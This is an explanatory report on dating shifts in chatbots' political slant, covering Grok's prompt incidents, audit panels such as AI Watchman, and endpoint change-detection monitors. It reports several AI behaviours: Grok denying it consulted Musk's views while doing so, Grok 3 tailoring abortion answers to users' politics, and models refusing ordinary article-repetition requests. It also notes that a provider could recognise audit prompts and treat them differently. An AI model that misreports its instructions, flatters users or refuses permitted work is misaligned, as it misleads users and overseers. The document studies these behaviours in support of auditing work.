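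Sampling a chatbot's current answers is an especially poor way to reconstruct its earlier ones after a scandal, because the company has usually just intervened. When Nolan put users' questions about Musk and misinformation to Grok for the February article, Grok answered that Musk amplifies disinformation. Someone who began sampling then would have found no sign of the instruction that had shielded Musk. In July, the first repair moved Grok's answers to the left for a few days, so a large sample from those days would have measured the effect of the repair.

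#### Asking the chatbot about its past

Asking a chatbot what it used to say is unreliable because a language model has no record of its past conversations with other people unless its maker supplies one. If it can search the web, it may find news reports about its own behaviour and repeat them as if from memory. xAI reported a similar error in Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as its name.

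A chatbot's description of its present instructions is not much more reliable. After the May incident, Grok gave the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the altered text of its prompt. Platformer warned against trusting this because chatbots make things up, though xAI later confirmed that somebody had altered the prompt. In July, Grok told AFP that it had no instructions to consult Musk's opinions. The published prompt supports that denial, but Grok 4 was consulting them anyway. Asking Grok such questions a thousand times would measure how often it gives a certain account of itself, not whether the account is true.

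### Records that preserve the old state

Several kinds of record do carry information from the earlier period, but each has a bias of its own.

#### Records kept by the company

Dated snapshots are biased towards the versions that a company chose to release and preserve. A faulty update that runs for 16 hours will rarely become a snapshot, so a series of snapshots makes a chatbot's history look more stable than it was.

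Preserved weights are more durable, because anyone who has downloaded a model can keep it. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran open models from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek locally, and could in principle run the same files again in ten years. xAI's GitHub page includes a public release of Grok-1, its first model. But the weights don't include the operator's prompt, filters or search tools. The business version of Grok gave neutral answers, so a researcher who had only the weights would probably have underestimated the slant that people saw on X.

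Archived prompts preserve only the instructions, not the model that followed them. An archive may also be incomplete, and a company that keeps its own has more reason to leave out an embarrassing instruction than a harmless one.

A company can use its logs to date a change to an approximate time of day, as xAI did in May and July. The logs date the edit, however, and somebody still has to show that the answers changed at the same time. This is easy when a prompt takes effect at once, but harder when a change reaches users in stages. Outsiders also depend on what the company chooses to publish. xAI issued its timelines after incidents that had already made headlines, and a company would probably never publish one for a mild slant that nobody complained about. The Decoder reported that xAI blamed the July posts on the prompt and not on the underlying model, which is also the less damaging explanation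 for the company. It may be true, but outsiders could not test it on the system that was running at the time.

xAI's own store of conversations would be the best record, but outsiders do not have access to it. The company could have graded a random sample from every hour of 7 and 8 July, then used ordinary change-point methods to estimate the onset with a sampling gap of one hour.

#### Records kept by the public

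Public replies on X come closest to such a store. Each one shows the time and usually the question, so a researcher who collected all of them could work out what share was slanted in each hour. The May incident was unusually easy to date because the answers were so out of place. Suppose a question about baseball had one chance in 100,000 of producing a reply about South African farmers before the change, and one in five after it. A single such reply would multiply the odds that the change had happened by 20,000, compared with 1.7 for the colleague's two saved answers in the earlier example.

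Deletion can distort this record. Platformer reports that someone deleted many of Grok's "white genocide" replies within hours. If 300 of 1,000 replies are slanted and someone deletes 200 of the 300, the slanted share of the remaining replies falls from 30% to 12.5%. If the earliest slanted replies are deleted, the onset will also seem later than it was. The surviving replies can still contradict a company's timeline. For example, an authentic reply that brought up white genocide in response to a baseball question, posted at 1 a.m. on 14 May, would cast serious doubt on a start at 3:15.

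The mix of questions is another source of bias. Once a chatbot's odd behaviour becomes news, people tag it to provoke more of it, and the share of slanted replies can rise even if the system does not change again. Comparing only replies to similar questions reduces this problem. Public replies also cover only one version of the product. On the evening of 8 July, the X account was frozen while the private tab still worked.

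User screenshots are the most common record and the hardest to use. People post the answers they find funny or shocking and rarely post the dull ones, so a collection of screenshots has no denominator. The expected number on a given day is

$$\text{screenshots}=N\times p\times q,$$

where $N$ is the number of people who ask, $p$ is the probability of a slanted answer, and $q$ is the probability that someone who gets one posts it. If 1,000 people ask, 1% get a slanted answer and one in ten of those posts it, one screenshot appears. If the screenshot goes viral and 50,000 people try the question the next day, 50 more appear, although the slant rate is still 1%.

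An authentic screenshot therefore shows only that the chatbot could give such an answer by that date. The date is a poor estimate of when the slant began because it can be too late or too early. A slant that produces one posted screenshot every ten days will, on average, go unnoticed for its first ten days. But a chatbot that gives a striking answer once in 10,000 attempts will produce occasional screenshots long before any change.

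A cropped screenshot can also hide earlier messages in which the user steered the conversation. Musk himself explained the July posts by saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". But screenshots can preserve deleted posts. Jeremy Howard captured a since-deleted post by Babuschkin about why xAI did not protect its system prompts, which allowed Willison to quote it. Screenshots are most useful as leads to the original replies, or as a reason to search an archive around a particular date.

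### An archive of Grok 3 conversations

Systematic archives avoid most of these problems, as a comparison by Timoneda shows. In early February 2026, Timoneda had collected 250 conversations about abortion with Grok 3 through the API. That July, Timoneda ran the same script on Grok 4.3. In each conversation, a scripted user gradually revealed one of five political identities, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, then asked whether abortion should be legal and pressed twice for a direct answer. GPT-5.5 scored the answers from both months on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). There were 150 answers for each identity and version:

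| User's identity | Grok 3: took a position | Grok 3: average score | Grok 4.3: took a position | Grok 4.3: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.2 | 29% | 4.4 |
| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.1 | 15% | 5.1 |
| Undecided | 0% | – | 7% | 3.3 |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.9 | 33% | 3.6 |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.0 | 16% | 0.8 |

When Grok 3 took a position, it tended to give liberal answers to liberals and conservative answers to conservatives. Grok 4.3 still gave conservatives conservative answers, but it gave strong liberals answers near the middle of the scale. It also took a position with conservatives far more often than Grok 3 had.

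This change barely shows in an average over all the answers. Timoneda found that if each refusal counts as a 5, the average is 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3. Both averages are close to 5 because most answers were refusals. Grok 3 took a position in only 100 of its 750 answers, and Grok 4.3 in 150. Among the answers that took a position, the average fell from about 5.7 to 3.6.

The evidence is strongest for strongly liberal users. Grok 3 took a position with them 34 times, and 28 of those answers followed the second request for a direct answer, so they come from 28 separate conversations. Grok 3's average for strongly conservative users rests on only two answers. Moderate conservatives got milder answers from Grok 4.3 than from Grok 3. The shift to the right came from the loss of liberal answers to liberal users and from more frequent answers to conservatives. There is little sign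 that the conservative answers became more extreme.

The new pattern could have begun with Grok 4 or with any later release up to 4.3. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, before Timoneda tested Grok 3, so the comparison does not place the change within the five months between the two sets of conversations. As Timoneda notes, the data also cannot show whether xAI intended the change.

By the time of the paper, Grok 3 could no longer be queried, and the comparison was possible only because Timoneda had saved the February conversations. The same grader could still score them alongside the July ones. The July study also included users who revealed nothing about their politics before asking about abortion. The February archive has no such conversations, so there is no way to find out how Grok 3 would have answered those users on the same script.

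## Regular monitoring of political answers, 2024 to 2026

Timoneda's saved conversations covered one topic in two separate months. A standing panel covers many topics and collects answers on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a change, so earlier answers already exist when someone asks when a slant began. Vasilyev's month of daily scores was a small panel of this kind, and three larger projects have run for longer.

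### The 2024 US election study

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* collected answers from 12 systems between 23 July and 12 November 2024. MIT CSAIL puts the total at more than 16 million answers. Eight of the systems were models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google without internet access, and four could search the web. The researchers asked most questions every day through the API, at a temperature at or near zero. Once a week they also asked 32 control questions about mathematics, medicine and general knowledge.

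The researchers divided the election questions into two types. "Endogenous" questions, such as how the election process works, should get the same answer all season. "Exogenous" questions, such as who will win, might get different answers as the campaign develops. A change to the model can affect both types, whereas news should affect only the exogenous questions.

To compare such varied answers, the researchers converted each one into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each question, they measured how far each day's answer was from the average over the whole study. These distances show sudden steps on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The October step appears only in GPT-4o, and OpenAI pointed that model name at a newer version between 2 and 3 October. The researchers found no clear explanation for the September steps.

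The step on 3 September may come from the study rather than the models. It appears in several Claude and GPT models, though not in Gemini, and at least two of the Claude models were dated snapshots, which are meant to stay fixed. Two rival companies are unlikely to alter their models on the same day, but an edit to the researchers' software could affect the results for both. The researchers also switched to a different Perplexity model at about that date, so they were apparently working on the software. This evidence is circumstantial, but anyone dating a political change to 3 September would first have to rule out a software edit.

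The steps are also weak evidence about slant. Before 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically answered a question about vote shares by saying that an accurate prediction was not possible. Afterwards, it apologised and said it could not predict the result. The distances between embeddings reflect this change of wording, but they don't show in which political direction, if any, the answers moved.

Measuring distance from the overall average can also hide a change. Suppose a question's embedding is $a$ before a single lasting change and $b$ after it, and a fraction $f$ of the sampling dates come before the change. The average is then $m = fa+(1-f)b$, and the distances from it are

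$$\|a-m\|=(1-f)\,\|a-b\|,\qquad \|b-m\|=f\,\|a-b\|.$$

If the change comes halfway through, the two distances are equal and the plot shows no step. (The study used the angle between embeddings instead of this distance, but the result at the halfway point is the same if $a$ and $b$ have the same length.) In this study, a change around 17 September would not show up in the plot. Comparing the averages before and after each candidate date avoids the problem.

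Daily sampling can place a large step within about one day, as with GPT-4o. A step in the answers to the control questions can be placed within a week at best. The researchers reported visible steps but gave no interval for the dates. According to the election study, the shaded bands in the plots show how much the questions differ from one another, so they are not confidence intervals.

### AI Watchman

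In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe AI Watchman, a system that tracks what chatbots refuse to write. They chose 421 topics, mostly from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects, and grouped them into 52 categories. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia articles on these topics, saving a fixed version of each so that later edits could not affect the results. In every round, the system asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat each article. It also runs the articles through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter that flags harmful text.

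Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. Refusing articles about one side's concerns more often than the other's would be a slant, but a refusal alone is not. Many of the refusals had no obvious political content. GPT-4.1 gave the article's length as a reason in about 70% of its refusals.

The paper says that the system queries the chatbots "biweekly", which can mean twice a week or every two weeks. It must mean every two weeks here, because the stated reason is that a round takes about ten days. The moderation endpoint ran weekly. In August 2026, Metaxa and Engler described the whole system as weekly. Metaxa helped to build it, so the schedule may have changed by then. The recorded rounds from 2025 were irregular:

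| Model | Date of round | Queries completed | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18 August | 2,650 | 3.58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26 August | 3,774 | 4.85% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 September | 3,774 | 5.14% |
| GPT-5 | 15 August | 3,774 | 0.77% |
| GPT-5 | 29 August | 2,650 | 1.06% |
| GPT-5 | 2 September | 3,774 | 1.17% |

(A full round has more queries than articles because some articles belong to several topics.)

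Each date is when a batch of answers was completed, so an individual answer may be older. Incomplete rounds are a more serious problem. DeepSeek's refusal rate in English rose from 2.54% in mid-August to 4.66% at the end of the month, but the later round completed only 1,480 queries, and the number of refusals fell from 96 to 69. If those 1,480 queries happened to include many of the articles that DeepSeek always refused, the rate could have risen without any change in DeepSeek's behaviour.

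#### The rises on Israel and abortion

Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, so the onset falls within a 14-day range. If the rise came in one step, the round on 26 August could narrow that range to the eight days before it or the six days after it.

GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion articles rose from 0% to 20% on 2 September. The previous round, on 29 August, was incomplete. The change began within those four days if that round included the relevant articles, but could date back to 15 August if it missed them. Metaxa and Engler report that GPT-5's rate returned to its usual level a week after the rise. GPT-4.1's rate for abortion reached 30% in the week of 8 September.

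Both rises are based on very few answers. Each topic has about ten articles, and the system requests each article once per round. GPT-5's rise came from two refusals, for "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". If refusals were equally likely in both rounds, two refusals among 20 answers would both fall in the later round about 24% of the time.

Dai and colleagues therefore ran some of the abortion prompts another 100 times on GPT-4.1. It explicitly refused the article "Abortion" 88 times. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had never refused that article in the regular rounds. If the refusal rate for "Abortion" had been 88% all along, there would have been only about a 1.4% chance of seeing no explicit refusal in either full round, on 26 August or 1 September. This is fair evidence that the refusal rate for this article changed, but it is weaker than it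 looks because the researchers picked the article after seeing it change. They reported no similar check for GPT-5 or for Israel. For both topics, they reported a visible rise between rounds but no confidence interval for its date.

### "Changing Tunes"

*Changing Tunes* tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks, using 200 questions that covered 12 political topics and were based on real changes in regulation. The models generally stayed neutral, but their answers drifted slightly to the right. The drift was larger for some topics and models and often coincided with new releases.

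The models also hedged more over time. Hedging could account for part of the rightward drift in any model that started left of centre, just as less emphatic answers may explain GPT-4's milder scores on the Political Compass Test.

Weekly testing can date a single large shift to within seven days. A slow drift has no single start date, so a monthly rate of change may describe it better. The paper's abstract describes shifts only as coinciding with releases and gives no range of possible dates for any of them.

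### Episodes that fall between samples

A panel that runs once a week has a 1 in 7 chance of catching a one-day episode, or 1 in 14 if it runs every two weeks. The faulty code update to Grok's X account in July 2025 was live for 16 hours, so a weekly panel that took only a few minutes to run would have had about a 1 in 10 chance of catching it.

Repeated episodes are easier to find. If a one-day episode happens five times, on unrelated days of the week, a weekly panel has a 54% chance of catching at least one. The chance reaches 90% at 15 episodes. A panel that always runs on the same weekday could miss every episode if they all fall on another weekday, perhaps because engineers test new versions then. Choosing a random day each week prevents this, though the chance of catching any given one-day episode is still 1 in 7.

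Spreading a round over ten days, as AI Watchman may do, makes an episode more likely to affect some of the answers, but a one-day episode would affect only about a tenth of them. If the refusal rate rose from 2% to 22% for one day, the average for the round would rise to 4%, which would look like a small change lasting ten days.

When a weekly panel detects an episode, researchers can't tell at first whether the change lasted an hour or will be permanent. If the samples a week earlier and a week later are both normal, the episode lasted less than 14 days. Sampling again within hours of an odd result is much more informative. Researchers can also ask a small fixed set of questions every day and run the full panel once a week. Asking 50 questions a day adds 350 a week, less than a tenth of one full AI Watchman round.

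### False alarms across many topics

Retesting many topics on every date produces many false findings. Testing 52 categories on 20 dates takes 1,040 tests, and at the 5% level about 52 of them will show a change even if nothing changes. AI Watchman follows five systems, counting DeepSeek in English and Chinese separately, so testing them all on this schedule would produce about 260 false alarms.

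The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 1,040 tests then has to reach a level of 0.05/1,040, or about 0.005%. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, however the tests are related. But with only one answer per article, a chatbot that refused none of ten articles in one round would have to refuse all ten in the next for the change to be significant, since nine would fall just short. With 20 answers per article, a rise in the refusal rate from 0% to 20% across those ten articles would easily be significant.

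The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the changes that an analyst reports, for example to 10%. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{0.10\,k}{1040},$$

then reports the first $k$ changes. If 20 changes qualify, the weakest needs a p-value of only 0.19%, about 40 times the Bonferroni limit. This suits a screening system, where a few false leads do little harm. It is less suitable for a public claim about one topic, because any particular change on the list may be false. The standard guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or positively related, and successive rounds can violate this, since a chance high in one round produces a rise followed by a fall.

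An analyst can also repeatedly shuffle the dates, keeping all the categories from one date together, and note the largest jump in any category each time. A jump in the actual record counts only if it is larger than the largest jump in 95% of the shuffled records. Keeping the categories together accounts for articles that belong to several topics. The method needs a reasonably long record, because three rounds can be arranged in only six ways, so no result can be rarer than one in six.

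An analyst can use new answers to confirm a suspected change without these corrections, as long as they choose the prompts and the test before collecting the answers. If the analyst retests 52 false alarms once each at the 5% level, only two or three should be significant again. But new answers measure only the present rate, so the comparison still depends on answers saved earlier.

### World events and comparison chatbots

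News can directly affect a chatbot's answers through web search. If a model has no search and is asked to repeat a fixed article, news can affect its answers only indirectly, when the owner responds to events by changing a filter or retraining the model.

Comparing the chatbot with others helps to separate these causes. If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the slant rates of the chatbot under study before and after an event, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are those of a comparison chatbot, the estimated change specific to the first chatbot is

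$$(T_2-T_1)-(C_2-C_1).$$

Suppose news coverage raises the rate of every chatbot with web search by 15 points, and one owner also rewrites its chatbot's system prompt, which adds another 10. That chatbot's rate rises by 25 points and its rival's by 15, so the difference between the two increases is 10 points, which is the effect of the rewritten prompt.

The method fails if the news affects the two chatbots differently. A rival without web search would show no rise, so the whole 25 points would be wrongly attributed to the owner. The method also fails if both owners respond to the event. Before the 2024 election, OpenAI and Google both announced precautions for election-related answers. If two companies restricted their chatbots' answers equally in the same week, the difference would be zero even though both had acted. An unrelated update to the rival can also create a false change, so using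 several rivals and taking the median of their changes is safer.

A model is a poor control for another model from the same company when the aim is to detect company policy. GPT-5's refusals on Israel did not rise when GPT-4.1's did, which suggests that the cause was specific to GPT-4.1. On abortion, however, GPT-5's refusals rose first and GPT-4.1's rose about a week later. If one policy reached the two models at different times, the difference between them would change when it reached the first model, then shrink or disappear when it reached the second.

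Researchers can also compare topics within the same chatbot. GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel rose, while its refusals on related topics, such as the global image of other countries, stayed fairly stable. A general fault or a new tendency to refuse long texts is therefore a less likely cause. The control topics must be ones that the suspected change would not affect. Articles on religion and abortion would be a bad control for abortion, because a new rule about abortion would probably affect them too.

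A sensible control can still give a misleading result. In the election study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to exogenous questions shifted around 24 September, while its answers to endogenous questions did not. News should produce that pattern, but this version had no internet access. The researchers concluded that the system itself had probably changed in a way that mainly affected questions about the current campaign.

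### Dating a change before explaining it

An analyst should estimate when a slant began before looking for announcements or news that might explain it, because a wide range of possible dates will often include a relevant event by chance. If a company announces something relevant every ten days on average, at irregular times, a 14-day range will contain at least one announcement about 75% of the time, compared with about 10% for a one-day range.

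An analyst who already has an event in mind can also steer the analysis towards it without meaning to. There are usually several reasonable ways to group topics, treat refusals or choose a threshold, and each may give a slightly different date. If the analyst keeps the version that matches the event, the match is no longer evidence that the event and the change are connected.

Splitting the data at the date of an event creates a similar problem. The election study compared the traits that models associated with each candidate before and after 5 August, when Kamala Harris became the Democratic nominee, with the caveat that the analysis was not causal. The comparison would show a difference even if the change had come much later. If a score had risen by 10 points on 3 September and stayed there, the average after 5 August would be about 7 points higher than the average before it.

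A change in answers can also be linked to an event that came after it. Dai and colleagues noted that GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose in the week when Texas passed a bill against mailing abortion medication. But the monitoring round that showed the rise ended on 2 September, and the bill passed on 3 September. Its passage can't have caused the rise, although the debate before it could have.

A better procedure is to fix the panel, the scoring and the statistical method first, then calculate the confidence set and save it with a date. The analyst consults a list of events, from sources chosen in advance, only after that. The number of matches between shifts and events also needs to be compared with the number expected by chance. Suppose a company released six versions during the 36 weeks of "Changing Tunes", each in a different week. An unrelated shift would fall in a release week about one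 time in six. If four out of five shifts did so, chance would be a poor explanation, because it would produce at least that many matches only about 0.3% of the time.

An analyst who uses release dates as a prior in a Bayesian estimate can't then cite the estimate's agreement with a release as further evidence, because the release dates helped produce the estimate.

### The case for permanent monitoring

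Metaxa and Engler argue that researchers should monitor chatbots continuously, much as economists and sociologists follow the same households for decades. Chatbots change often, their answers disappear, they run inside larger systems of filters and tools, and they adapt to individual users. So an occasional audit can't provide the record needed to study, for example, whether chatbots influenced an election. Metaxa and Engler don't expect companies to supply that record, because social media companies gave researchers unreliable access to data and AI companies have similar incentives.

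Even frequent sampling through an API misses the filters and personal memories of the consumer app. The election study left out consumer chatbots because they limited the number of questions and because stopping earlier chats from influencing later ones would have required new accounts every day. A company could also recognise the prompts of a public panel such as AI Watchman, which publishes its articles and code, and treat them differently. Keeping some prompts secret would provide a check on this.

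Cost is the most immediate obstacle. The election study cost its researchers $33,482 for less than four months, and OpenAI and Google donated another $11,300 in credits. Dai and colleagues estimate that running AI Watchman every week for a year on GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek would cost $11,180 to $14,300 in API fees if each prompt is sent once. Metaxa and Engler recommend sending each prompt 15 to 25 times, which would raise that to about $168,000 to $358,000. They want AI companies to offer researchers cheaper access, and universities and foundations to share the infrastructure. They also call for a new federal research programme and for legal protection for auditors, since some companies may sue to discourage audits.

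Repeating only some of the prompts would save most of this money. Over the summer of 2025, GPT-4.1 was inconsistent on 173 articles, sometimes repeating an article and sometimes refusing it. Asking for each of those another 20 times would add 3,460 queries to a round of 3,774, roughly doubling the total instead of increasing it twentyfold. The system would still ask for each remaining article once, and could ask again for any that GPT-4.1 newly refused.

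## Monitors that detect any change in a model, 2025 to 2026

A political panel like AI Watchman needs thousands of long answers per round, so few researchers could afford to run one every hour. A cheaper kind of monitor sends short, non-political, often meaningless prompts to an *endpoint*, the address programs use to reach a provider's model, and raises an alarm when the distribution of replies changes. Researchers can then check whether the model's slant changed at the same time.

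Providers' own records have too many gaps to replace such monitors. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked what nine AI companies publish about changes to the models they serve. Eight kept a public changelog, but at most four documented changes in the behaviour of an existing version. Only two published a list of which dated snapshot each unpinned name pointed to. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

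*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes "product drift", where a provider replaces the model behind a name, from "version drift", where the model stays the same but the provider delivers it differently. The monitors detect both but can't identify which one occurred.

### Comparing large samples of text

The most direct method is to collect many texts on two occasions and compare their measurable features. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, had five OpenAI models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, then measured features such as length, vocabulary and emotional tone. For each feature they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

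$$D=\max_x\,|F_1(x)-F_2(x)|.$$

If the feature is word count, $F_1(x)$ is the share of texts in the first sample with at most $x$ words, and $F_2(x)$ is the corresponding share in the second. The test does not require either distribution to have a particular shape.

An update can arrive while a sample is still being collected, so Dima and colleagues also compared mixtures of texts from an older and a newer model. With 11,000 texts per sample, comparing word counts alone detected a 3-percentage-point difference in the newer model's share 97% of the time, but never a 2-point difference. With 22,000 texts, it detected a 2-point difference 84% of the time, but never a 1-point difference.

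This limit follows from the formula. If the newer model's share differs by a fraction $\delta$ between two samples, the underlying gap $D$ cannot exceed $\delta$. To detect a change at the 5% level with two samples of $n$ texts each, the test needs a measured gap of about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 0.018 for 11,000 texts and 0.013 for 22,000. A new version that handled only 1% of requests, as might happen at the start of a phased release, would therefore usually go undetected at either sample size.

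The method can also detect a changed system prompt. Dima and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 write 3,000 book reviews under each of three system prompts. One was neutral, and the other two told the model to ignore the statement that followed, which said it was the saddest or the happiest ever. Individual reviews looked ordinary, but the test distinguished all three sets. On a scale from −1 to +1, average sentiment was 0.58 with the neutral prompt, 0.42 with the sad one and 0.48 with the happy one. Because both additions lowered sentiment, the direction of the shift did not reveal which one the model had been given.

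### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Thousands of texts per comparison are too many for hourly monitoring. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) got far more information from each request. For each token (a word or part of a word) in a reply, some APIs also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely candidates. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x", asked for a one-token reply, and recorded the 5 to 20 log probabilities returned with it.

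These numbers fluctuate even when the model is unchanged, because other users' requests and differences between machines slightly alter the calculation. The method therefore compares averages. If $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in two sets of replies, and $m$ different tokens appear, the test statistic is

$$S=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}|\bar a_i-\bar b_i|.$$

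To find out whether $S$ is larger than chance would produce, the analyst repeatedly shuffles the replies between the two sets and recalculates it.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is chance. The method's AUC was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for repeating a 100-question algebra test and 0.670 for comparing longer answers. It could detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with the log-probability method, $332 with the algebra test and $146 with the longer answers.

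They then followed 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. Each hour, they calculated $S$ between two adjacent windows of 24 replies, roughly one day and the next. They flagged a suspected change when $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

This rule was much less sensitive than the laboratory test. An $S$ of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so a mild adjustment to a model could easily have gone unnoticed. The rule raised no alarms for the 19 OpenAI endpoints in a combined 6.9 years of tracking. By the rule of three, that is still compatible with up to 0.43 large changes per endpoint per year, and it is only weak evidence about small changes.

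Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, and none confirmed a specific one. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. Coverage was also limited, as only 23% of reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned log probabilities.

### Prompts with two nearly tied replies

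A second method from the same group, B3IT, works without log probabilities (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). It relies on "border inputs", prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the reply.

Let $g$ be the difference between the model's internal scores for the top two tokens and $T$ the temperature. If all other tokens are far behind, the probability of the leading token is

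$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}.$$

At an exact tie, $p$ is 50%. Suppose an update moves the scores apart by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, $p$ rises to 51.2%, and detecting the change would take about 25,000 replies on each side of the update. At a temperature of 0.01, $p$ rises to 99.3%, and a handful of replies would be enough. With an ordinary prompt, where the gap might be 2, the same update would have no visible effect at that low temperature, because the leading token would be chosen almost every time both before and after. Chauvin and colleagues proved that, in general, as the temperature approaches zero, the ratio of signal to noise grows without limit for tied prompts and shrinks to zero for all others.

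Exact ties should almost never occur, but computers round the scores, and noise from other requests tips near-ties either way. B3IT finds border inputs by sending very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get more than one reply. A prompt with two equally likely replies passes this test 75% of the time. The monitor records 50 replies to each of five border inputs for reference, then collects three replies to each at every check. All three replies to an evenly balanced prompt will match by chance a quarter of the time, but this will happen for all five prompts at once in only about one in 1,000 checks.

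On a larger set of altered models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best other method that used only the text of the replies reached 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. But B3IT found usable prompts on only 73% to 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints in the main search. An update can also destroy the ties these prompts depend on, so B3IT may have to repeat the search after each change.

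Chauvin and colleagues ran B3IT once a day on 53 endpoints for 23 days. They counted a change only if the replies stayed close to the reference for at least four days and then differed from it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this rule. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, a company that hosts open models. On 29 January 2026 the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Two other changes, both on endpoints for a DeepSeek model, may be related to a similar redirect that Together AI announced on 23 January, but they occurred at other providers.

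### Fingerprints and accumulated evidence

A monitor that tests for a change every hour has many chances to raise a false alarm. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested the common practice of repeating a 5% significance test whenever a new observation arrives. This practice raised a false alarm in 75% of the records with no change. In records with a real change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change.

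Stability Monitor, which Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, uses e-values to avoid this. An e-value is a non-negative number calculated from the data. If nothing has changed, its expected value is at most 1, so a large e-value is evidence of a change. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that an analyst can multiply e-values from successive checks without losing validity. If nothing changes, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the analyst checks.

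The monitor works in four steps:

1. It sends 800 short requests, made up of a fixed set of prompts repeated many times, and converts the first token of each reply into a list of numbers. The result is a "fingerprint", which according to Leshin and colleagues usually takes less than ten minutes to collect.
2. It compares the new fingerprint with a baseline using the energy distance. For replies $X$ and $X'$ from the first fingerprint and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the second, this is $2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|-\mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|-\mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|$. It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and grows as replies from different fingerprints become less alike than replies from the same one. The monitor adds up the distances for all the prompts.
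3. It shuffles the replies between the two fingerprints many times to get a p-value.
4. It uses e-value methods to combine the p-values since the baseline. If the evidence passes a threshold, it records a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

The false-alarm guarantee for a product of e-values requires each new e-value to have an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier results. Comparing every fingerprint with the same baseline does not ensure this, because an unusual baseline would make several p-values small at once.

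Leshin and colleagues tested the system on models they ran themselves, taking a fingerprint every hour. They tried five kinds of change: a different model family, a newer version, different serving software, compression of the weights to lower precision, and a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The first four triggered an alarm at the next fingerprint, while the temperature change took 18 fingerprints to detect. They saw no false alarms, but ran too few tests to show that false alarms are rare.

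They also followed one open model, Kimi K2, at several providers in November 2025. The endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's maker, showed no changes, while DeepInfra's triggered an alarm at nearly every fingerprint. In December, the system flagged a change at another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but its cause was unrelated to political or owner-favouring slant.

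### The alarm date is not the onset

Each monitor needs time to collect enough evidence, so its alarm comes after the change. This *detection delay* is easy to calculate for log probability tracking. Imagine that a model changes at noon on 3 March and its log probabilities shift by 1.8 on average. After $k$ hours, $k$ of the 24 replies in the newer window come from the changed model, so, leaving noise aside,

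$$S\approx 1.8\times\frac{k}{24}.$$

$S$ first exceeds 1.0 after 14 hours, so the alarm comes at 2 a.m. on 4 March at the earliest. $S$ peaks at noon on 4 March, when the older window contains only replies from before the change and the newer window only replies from after it. The boundary between the windows is then noon on 3 March, which is a better estimate of the onset than the time of the alarm.

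The delay depends on the size of the change. A shift of 1.2 would trigger the alarm after 21 hours, and a shift of 1.0 or less would never trigger it. A 16-hour change, like the faulty update to Grok's X account, would fill at most two-thirds of a window, so it would trigger the alarm only if the shift were more than 1.5. B3IT would not flag a change that short because of its persistence rule. It flags a lasting change only after four days of altered replies, although the daily record can place the onset between two consecutive checks.

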